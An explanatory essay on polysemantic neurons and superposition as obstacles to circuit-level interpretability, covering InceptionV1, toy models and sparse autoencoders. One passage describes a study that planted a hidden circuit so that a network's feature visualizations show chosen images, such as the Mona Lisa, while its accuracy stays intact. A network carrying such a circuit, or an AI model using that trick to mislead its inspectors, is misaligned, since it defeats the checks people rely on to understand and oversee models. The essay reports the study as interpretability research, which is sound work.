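# Polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to circuit-level interpretability

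## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and why they block circuit analysis

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier, fires for the faces of cats, the legs of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons matter mainly to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network computes its output by studying its internal parts. One method is to find out what each neuron responds to, then read the connections between neurons as the steps of a procedure. This can work very well when each neuron involved responds to one kind of thing, but if a neuron responds to three kinds, each of its connections is ambiguous.

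These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation, a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j), where w_ij is the weight from neuron i to neuron j and b_j is the constant. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In an image network, each neuron repeats this calculation at every position in the image, so it has one activation per position. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors, so nobody assigns each neuron a role.

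A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a car. A single neuron may represent it, or a weighted combination of neurons may, which researchers call a direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out this approach to interpreting networks, defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a circuit's nodes to be whole components of the network as well as features. Under either definition, a circuit is a small part of the network that carries out an identifiable task, and its weights are supposed to show how.

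A weight can be interpreted only by someone who already understands the two neurons it connects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a weight to a line in a computer program such as y = x + 5, which means nothing unless one knows what x and y stand for.

### A circuit that researchers could read

The showcase example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries. Each has a preferred orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it. Together the ten cover most orientations, and some neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill the gaps.

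Mature curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. The connection from one crude curve detector to one mature curve detector is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc that matches the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. A short piece of curve at any point along the arc therefore excites the later neuron if it runs in the right direction. When the two neurons prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

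That is an algorithm for finding curves, read from the network's weights. The account is simplified, because the grid is the product of two successive steps and ignores a cut-off at zero between them, and a long tail of smaller weights remains unexplained. But the interpretation passed a hard test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the algorithm to build curve neurons by hand, and these artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

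All of this depends on the curve detectors being monosemantic, or "pure" in the early vocabulary, and *Curve Detectors* treats purity as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand for one neuron, 3b:379, without seeing the activations. The images that activated it strongly were curves. Weighted by how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent, and the article attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. It concludes that any second function would have to be rare. The investigators had expected to spend a week on the curve detector family but took months, even though these neurons are in an early layer and respond to stimuli that anyone can draw.

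### Unit 4e:55

Unit 55 in mixed4e, several layers later, is hard to analyse in the same way. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) came across it in *Feature Visualization* while working on a way to generate images that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats this 2,560 times. On its own, this produces high-frequency noise, so they also shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes.

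Optimizing a single image to excite a neuron may reveal only one of the things that excite it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimized several images together and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image, they computed a matrix of how strongly each pair of the layer's channels responds together, summed over positions. The diversity term penalizes the cosine similarity between the matrices of every pair of images, which favours images that excite the same neuron in different ways.

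Images optimized without the diversity term suggested that another neuron, unit 143 of layer mixed4a, detected the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. With the term added, some images had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description. The real photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with about the right texture and colour.

The diverse images for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, *Zoom In* described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The lists differ slightly, and both may be incomplete. A fox's face may be similar enough to a cat's to count as the same case. Both lists include cars, which make the neuron hard to explain.

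Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron detects a single feature common to cats and cars, such as the face-like layout of headlights and a grille. The generated images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and a face-like layout would not explain the legs. Optimization also keeps what raises the activation, so if only a shared layout mattered, one would expect images of that layout, without whiskers in one and bodywork in another.

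This is a good argument but not proof, and neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things have turned out to detect a single thing before. Unit 406 of layer mixed4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles, but real photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, concede that they cannot totally rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. The cup neuron's unifying property was obvious once someone named it, but neither account of 4e:55 proposes one.

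How confidently we can judge whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what each kind of evidence can rule out. Feature visualization helps separate what causes a neuron to activate from what is merely correlated with it, which dataset examples cannot do alone. For example, many of the photographs that most excite the curve neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so the photographs alone could suggest a clock detector. Generated images show curves, so the clocks are incidental. However, visualization cannot rule out a second stimulus that excites the neuron more weakly, because it searches for the maximum activation. Dataset examples, which are real inputs collected at several strengths of activation, can reveal a weaker stimulus if it occurs in the dataset. They also guard against artefacts of visualization, since the diversity term can itself add unrelated things, such as eyes, to a generated image.

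Trust in visualization has since weakened. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) inserted a small circuit into InceptionV1 that distinguishes natural images from synthetic ones and switches a unit's behaviour accordingly. This let them make the visualizations show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Their test of the unaltered InceptionV1 is more worrying because it involved no such manipulation. They generated images for the network's output classes and compared the resulting activations with those from real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a generated image of a class were about as dissimilar to those from real images of that class as to those from images of other classes. They also proved that, without strong further assumptions,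 knowing where a function peaks guarantees almost nothing about its values elsewhere. They recommend using visualization for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods such as dataset samples.

Photographs of cats and of cars both activate 4e:55, so we know it responds to both without relying on generated images. But the claim that the two responses have no shared cause relies heavily on generated images, because features occur together in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one activates the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues tested units in the last layer, and their results do not show that the generated images of whiskers and bodywork are misleading. Still, the case against a hidden common property is weaker than it looked in 2020.

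### One thing seen from several sides

A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Unit 9 of layer mixed5a, for example, responds to several kinds of ball that look quite different from one another. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, and the weights show how. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Another neuron then takes input from both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and call the resulting neuron multifaceted. In their terms, a polysemantic neuron is also multifaceted, but its cases share no single property.

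When reading a circuit, we can treat a connection from the dog-head neuron to a later neuron as a single statement about dog heads, whichever way the dog faces. We can't do this for a connection from 4e:55, because that neuron responds to unrelated things.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic still depends on somebody's judgement of what belongs together. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts. This definition requires evidence of effects as well as responses, which is more than *Zoom In* offers for 4e:55, but it does not settle when two concepts are distinct. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads, for example, could count as two. Barez and colleagues describe the concepts in a typical mixed neuron as ones that *appear*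 unrelated "from a human perspective", and they allow that networks may use concepts that people have no words for.

### Are neurons special at all?

Researchers questioned early on whether individual neurons are meaningful units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activate single neurons with those that most activate random directions in activation space. They did this for a handwritten-digit network and the image classifier AlexNet, and both sets of images looked equally coherent to them. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that individual neurons have no special status in it.

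Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection by eye with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts. For each neuron, they took the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and divided the area where these overlapped a concept's marked regions by the total area of both. A neuron counted as a detector of the concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. They then took the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places and applied a random rotation, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and by less when the rotation was smaller. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual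 Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the top few images for a direction have something in common, which is an easy test to pass, while Bau and colleagues required a region-by-region match with a named concept. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported experience consistent with both findings, in that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. One reason to expect this difference is that the cut-off at zero applies to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' directions different from any others in the layer.

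None of this shows that each neuron responds to only one concept. When a neuron matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would count as a success. In the same study, human raters agreed with an earlier description for 194 of the 256 neurons in that fifth layer. But they only had to say whether it fitted most of 15 image patches, all drawn from the strongest activations, so a description of "cats" would pass even if a minority of the patches showed cars. Scores can also be too low, because a neuron that detects something missing from the concept list scores badly.

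Polysemanticity looked worse in language models. Their neurons sit in MLP layers, which alternate with layers that move information between words. In June 2022 Elhage and colleagues had people inspect neurons without knowing which kind of model they came from. The inspectors could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron in 35 per cent of cases for standard models, and in 60 per cent for models with an activation function designed to encourage neurons that respond to one thing. Elhage and colleagues judged polysemanticity "especially severe" in language models and regarded the failure to understand MLP layers as a major obstacle to progress.

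The other 65 per cent includes every neuron that a person could not make sense of in a short time, so it is not a count of polysemantic neurons. Some of these neurons may prove interpretable with more time or better tools. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few features) to InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons with no apparent interpretation help to represent features that do have one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the pessimism about neurons in language models, reporting that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. However, a sparse circuit, meaning one that uses few neurons, can still consist of polysemantic ones.

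### What one weight has to stand for

*Zoom In* argues that polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to analyze because a single weight can combine many connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

The problem is easier to see in a simplified example, where 4e:55 fires only for cats and cars, and an invented later neuron fires for living rooms and streets. A weight of +0.8 between them has four possible readings: cats are evidence for living rooms, cars are evidence for streets, cats are evidence for streets, and cars are evidence for living rooms. The first two readings are sensible, and the other two look like accidents. But the same weight applies to all four, so when 4e:55 has an activation of 1, the later neuron receives 0.8 whether the picture shows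 a cat or a car.

A sensible reading of a weight can still be wrong, because other neurons may cancel its effect. Suppose a third neuron fires only for cars, also with an activation of 1, and has a weight of −0.8 to the same later neuron. A cat still contributes 0.8, but a car activates both earlier neurons and contributes 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Cars no longer affect the later neuron, although the original weight has not changed, so it would be wrong to read that weight as "cars are evidence for streets". The mistake can be found only by checking the other neurons that respond to cars.

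If one feature is a direction u in one layer and another is a direction v in the next, the connection between them has strength uWvᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. This general rule, from the glossary of *Zoom In*, amounts to summing u_i W_ij v_j over all pairs of neurons. For two pure neurons, the sum has one term, and the weight is the connection strength. When features spread over several neurons, each weight contributes to many sums, one for every pair of features that involves the two neurons it connects. The sums are easy to compute once the directions are known, but in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions.

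Circuits usually run through more than two layers, and a path through neurons with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ meanings has k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ possible readings. Three neurons in a row give 8 readings if each has two meanings and 125 if each has five. Adding a fourth neuron raises these totals to 16 and 625. A path through pure neurons has one reading regardless of its length, which is why the curve circuit could be followed back towards the pixels.

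Twenty-five is an upper limit, however, and it depends on the assumption of five meanings. *Zoom In* lists three for its own example. Many of the candidate connections will have no effect, because other neurons cancel them, as with the cars above, or because they are too weak to raise the later neuron's activation above zero. In an image network, the spatial layout of the weights narrows the candidates further. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector whose weights favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom, an arrangement that is hard to interpret as anything but a car. There may therefore be only a few working connections behind a weight, but we can't tell which ones from the weight alone.

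Olah and colleagues say that one can still list the cases in which a polysemantic neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) turns such a list into a weighted sum of concepts, for instance so much "dog" plus so much "pet", and tests how well the sum predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs. One can also restrict the question to photographs that contain a cat and no car, where neuron 4e:55 has effectively one meaning and its weights become readable again.

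Restricting an explanation to one kind of input gives up much of the advantage of reading weights. Olah argues for reading weights because a network has far too many possible inputs to check, whereas the weights are a finite description that covers them all. An explanation of neuron 4e:55 that holds for pictures of cats must be worked out again for pictures of cars, and again for a picture of a street with a cat in it.

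## Why a network would mix unrelated features

The first evidence that mixing might be useful to a network came from InceptionV1's car detector, a neuron in layer mixed4c that seems to respond only to cars. Olah and colleagues followed its outgoing connections and found that the network spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. They had expected to find another neuron that detected only cars.

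Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so this must mean that mixing features helps the network do its task. They argue that the network they studied had already isolated cars before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing wasn't a side effect of recognizing both through the same steps. They suggest that mixing saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together, because a later layer can still recover the dog feature.

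The circuit shows that a network can mix two things it is able to tell apart, but not that the mixing helps. Testing that would require comparing the network with one that keeps cars separate, which might be just as accurate. The dog neurons may have picked up input from the car detector by chance early in training and kept it because it did no harm. One circuit in one model is also too little evidence to judge how common the pattern is.

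### More directions than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, named by Olah and colleagues, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. At least some neurons then have to carry several features, which would explain why they respond to unrelated things.

The hypothesis relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The activations of n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, which has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Two directions picked at random have a cosine of roughly 1/√n, so in a layer of 1,000 neurons they are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular.

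Features whose directions overlap can interfere with one another. Suppose a layer's activations are h = Σ_j x_j w_j, where x_j is the strength of feature j and w_j is its direction, a vector of length 1. Projecting h onto w_i to read off feature i gives x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j, where the sum is the interference from the other features. An absent feature adds nothing to this sum, so sparse features, which are present in few inputs, rarely interfere with one another.

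The smallest example has two features and a single linear unit, h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The next layer estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU, the neurons' usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other.

| Features present | Share of inputs | h | Estimates of x₁ and x₂ |
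|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) |

Suppose two features share one unit with opposite signs, and each independently has a value of 1 in 5 per cent of inputs and 0 in the rest. Exactly one feature is present in 9.5 per cent of inputs, and the next layer recovers it perfectly. Both are present in 0.25 per cent of inputs, where they cancel out and the next layer misses both. If the unit represented only the first feature, the network would miss the second in 5 per cent of inputs. The expected squared error, summed over both features, is therefore 0.05 without sharing and 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 with it.

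Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out this example for any probability p. The expected error is 2p² with sharing and p with a dedicated unit, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. They also show that the best linear decoder, which has no cut-off at zero, explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95 per cent here.

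How often the two features appear together also matters. If they always did, h would always be zero and both would be lost, whereas if they never did, sharing would do no harm. Cars and dogs are presumably closer to the second case.

### What training does in a toy model

That a good arrangement exists doesn't mean that training will find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with small networks and artificial data. In a real network nobody has a list of the true features, but here the experimenters chose them. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

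h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the loss L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. In a larger model, with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the sharing only gradually extended to the most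 important ones. The same network without the final ReLU always stored only the five most important features.

The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

The first sum in the loss shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second measures the interference between them. In a linear network, every overlap between features adds to the loss, so the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the interference that a lone feature i of strength 1 causes in feature j becomes I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)². A negative overlap then adds no interference, and a slightly negative b_j can cancel a small positive overlap. Most of the remaining interference comes from inputs that contain several features at once. As individual features become rarer, these inputs become rare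 much faster.

The switch from ignoring a feature to storing it in a shared dimension is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features occurred and how important the second was relative to the first, with ten networks at each setting. Depending on the setting, the second feature was not represented, had the dimension to itself, or shared it with the first in the arrangement W = [1, −1], the code in the table above. Each arrangement has its own loss, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where their losses cross.

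In the yes-or-no example, we can calculate when sharing becomes better than dropping the second feature. If the second feature is r times as important as the first, with r at most 1, dropping it gives a loss of rp and sharing gives a loss of (1 + r)p². Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below r/(1 + r), which is 50 per cent for equally important features but only 9 per cent when the second is a tenth as important as the first.

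A whole layer can still be in an intermediate state. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, describes a partial stage in which feature directions overlap but the network does not represent some features.

In at least one simplified model, rarity stands in for a more exact condition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats dimensions as a limited resource that the network divides among features. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, moderately important features get a fraction of a dimension only if E[x⁴]/E[x²]², where x is the feature's value, is above 3, the ratio for a normal distribution. If a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in a share p of inputs and 0 in the rest, the ratio is 1/p, so the feature has to be present in fewer than a third of inputs.

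The hidden layer in these models has no ReLU, so one can rotate all the directions in W together without changing the output. No single unit is special, so the results don't yet apply to individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues built a variant with h = ReLU(Wx), ten features and five neurons. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. With dense features, the neurons were monosemantic. As the features became sparser, more of the neurons became polysemantic. At some sparsity levels, both kinds appeared in the same network, as they do in InceptionV1, which has both curve detectors and the polysemantic unit 4e:55.

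This variant's designers note that its hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task, and that training reduces its effect where possible. They therefore trained another network on a task that needs the ReLU, outputting the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network handled more features than it had neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so they look monosemantic to anyone who checks only their strongest activations.

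Later work suggests that shared computation is harder to get than shared storage. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In 2025 Braun and colleagues reported that the network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an unintended linear component in the task, and removing that component eliminated the advantage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled half the features and dropped the others. When they penalized the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

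The toy models are good evidence that superposition can happen, and weaker evidence that it explains neurons like 4e:55. Elhage and colleagues gave the models data with sparse features that outnumbered the models' dimensions, so their results show what training does if real features are like that. They think superposition probably occurs in real networks too, but they are much less sure that features there form the same geometric arrangements, such as pentagons. Their finding that features that rarely occur together tend to share dimensions fits the car circuit well.

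### Mixing without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each feature its own. For example, with two features and two linear units, one unit can compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Both units respond to both features, but the two feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference, and adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues describe this as a 45-degree rotation of a code with one feature per neuron. Bau and colleagues' random rotation of a layer in AlexNet mixed its units in the same way.

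Applying a ReLU to each neuron encourages features to align with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also mentions noise during training as a possible cause of polysemanticity. Dropout, for instance, switches off random neurons, which may lead a network to store features redundantly across several neurons.

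In language models, some of the mixing may come from words that have several meanings. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic if one counts meanings, but it may simply respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier studies overlooked this possibility because they didn't check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

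### Collisions at the start of training

The most developed rival explanation is that mixing is left over from a network's random starting weights. The research post *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a model much like the toy model above, except that it has at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute hidden-layer activations.

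At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. The benefit of representing the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

In a network with m neurons, any given pair of features has a 1/m chance of having the same winning neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features can keep the neuron. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). In experiments with 256 features and between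 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts followed this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest.

A neuron produced by such a collision encodes x₁ − x₂, as in the worked example. In that example the two features shared a unit because there was only one, whereas here they share a neuron even though others are free. We can't tell which happened from the neuron alone. This weakens the inference from the car circuit, since the dog neurons could have acquired the car feature through such a collision.

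The result depends on a convenient choice of data. No input contained two features, so two features could share a neuron with opposite signs without causing an error. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, and training would tend to separate them. Most networks also train without a penalty on activations, a limitation acknowledged in the post. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024), which grew out of this work, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

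### Different causes, different cures

If the features are merely rotated, one can recover them by finding the right set of directions. There are no more of these directions than neurons, and because they are perpendicular, one can identify a direction, remove it and look for the next. This does not work under superposition, because removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps it. Instead, one has to find a set of directions larger than the number of neurons, as sparse autoencoders attempt to do. The alternative is to prevent superposition, either by making the layer wide enough to give every feature its own neuron or by penalizing activations. Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty eliminates superposition in their toy models but increases the loss.

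Neither of these preventive measures works well against collisions. The penalty that removes superposition in one toy model makes features settle on single neurons in the other, which preserves their collisions. Adding neurons reduces collisions only slowly. By the formula above, a layer with 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons would still have about 2,500 polysemantic neurons, and eliminating nearly all of them would take around 100 million neurons. But a collision may be easy to undo, because the network gains nothing from it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying the mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a bit longer, so that each copy might take over one feature. The paper reports no test of this idea.

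According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. They point out that this can't be determined from a list of what each neuron responds to. It would be strong evidence for superposition if a layer had more features than neurons and all of the features could be read back accurately from its activations, but researchers have to find the features before they can test this.

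## Experiments that try to remove the mixing

*Zoom In* expresses hope that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks whose neurons do not become polysemantic. Most later attempts at unfolding use sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe one layer of the network under study, which stays unchanged. Researchers run the original network on many inputs and record the layer's activations each time as a vector x. The autoencoder then takes two steps:

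f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a longer list f, with one number for each learned feature. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d_i by f_i and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. W_e, b_e, b_d and the directions are all learned. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations and pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few features. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

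Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cats produce the activations (1, 0), dogs (0, 1) and cars (0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to cars and to one animal. An encoder can separate the three by projecting the activations onto each feature's direction, subtracting 0.71, replacing negative results with zero and multiplying by 3.41. A cat then gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other two, and dogs and cars work the same way. But a picture with both a cat and a dog gives (1, 1), the same activations as a strong car signal. The penalty is lower for one car feature at 1.41 than for separate cat and dog features at 1 each, so the method relies on such combinations being rare.

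### Splitting 512 neurons into thousands of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this to a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They chose a simple encoder because more powerful methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

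One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Anyone studying individual neurons would have missed it, because the feature's direction gives a sizeable weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron that follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder learned only from activations, without information about their effect on the output.

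To find out whether the other features were as clear, investigator Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid being misled by the strongest activations, Jermyn looked at examples from eleven equally spaced activation levels and judged how well a single explanation fitted each level. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude used a written explanation of each unit to predict which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

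The gap in the human scores is too large to attribute to one scorer's taste, although a single judge from the team is weak evidence for the absolute scores. The model is also tiny, with only 512 neurons to cover all kinds of text. Mixing is probably unusually heavy as a result, so the neurons of a larger model might compare better.

### Back to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers of the image network where the problem first came up. In mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, some learned features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

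One of the neurons that respond to curves in two orientations, mixed3b/n/359, split mainly into a detector for each curve and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

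This fits Gorton's suspicion, but a higher penalty favours descriptions that use fewer features, regardless of what the network itself represents. For a picture with one curve, the penalty is smaller when a single dedicated feature describes it than when a double-curve feature is combined with a correction. The better argument for the split is that InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect a single curve, so the network is known to represent features like the two new detectors.

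Gorton presents these results as examples and does not argue that they form a general pattern. They also come from layers well before mixed4e, which contains the cat-and-car neuron (unit 55). Gorton trained a preliminary autoencoder on mixed4e, but used it only to measure how features spread over the layer's parallel branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines the same question in all the layers from mixed4a to mixed4e and reports features for animal poses, body parts and types of dog. Neither study reports what happens to unit 55, and there seems to be no published decomposition of it, although it is the best-known polysemantic neuron and sparse autoencoders are the best-known remedy.

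### What can go wrong with learned features

The autoencoder's most obvious fault is that its rebuilt activations differ from the originals. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's output, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit it gets from that layer. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5 per cent. However, extra features do not reduce the error evenly. Shi and colleagues' survey describes work by Engels and colleagues showing that larger autoencoders reconstruct mostly the same passages of text poorly as smaller ones do. An explanation built from learned features may therefore repeatedly omit the same parts of the computation.

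A second problem with adding features is feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace one. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. These features may reflect real distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can reward splitting even when no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 features achieved a lower total loss than the best set of two features at every penalty weight they tried up to about seven.

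Feature absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word beginning with S. If "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions, w₁ and w₂, and each is active with strength 1, the word "short" produces the activations w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder that has learned the true features needs both to represent the word, which gives a penalty of 2. Another autoencoder could replace w₂ with a combined direction, (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and switch off "begins with S" whenever the word is "short". It reconstructs the activations just as accurately, but its penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors a feature for "words beginning with S, except *short*".

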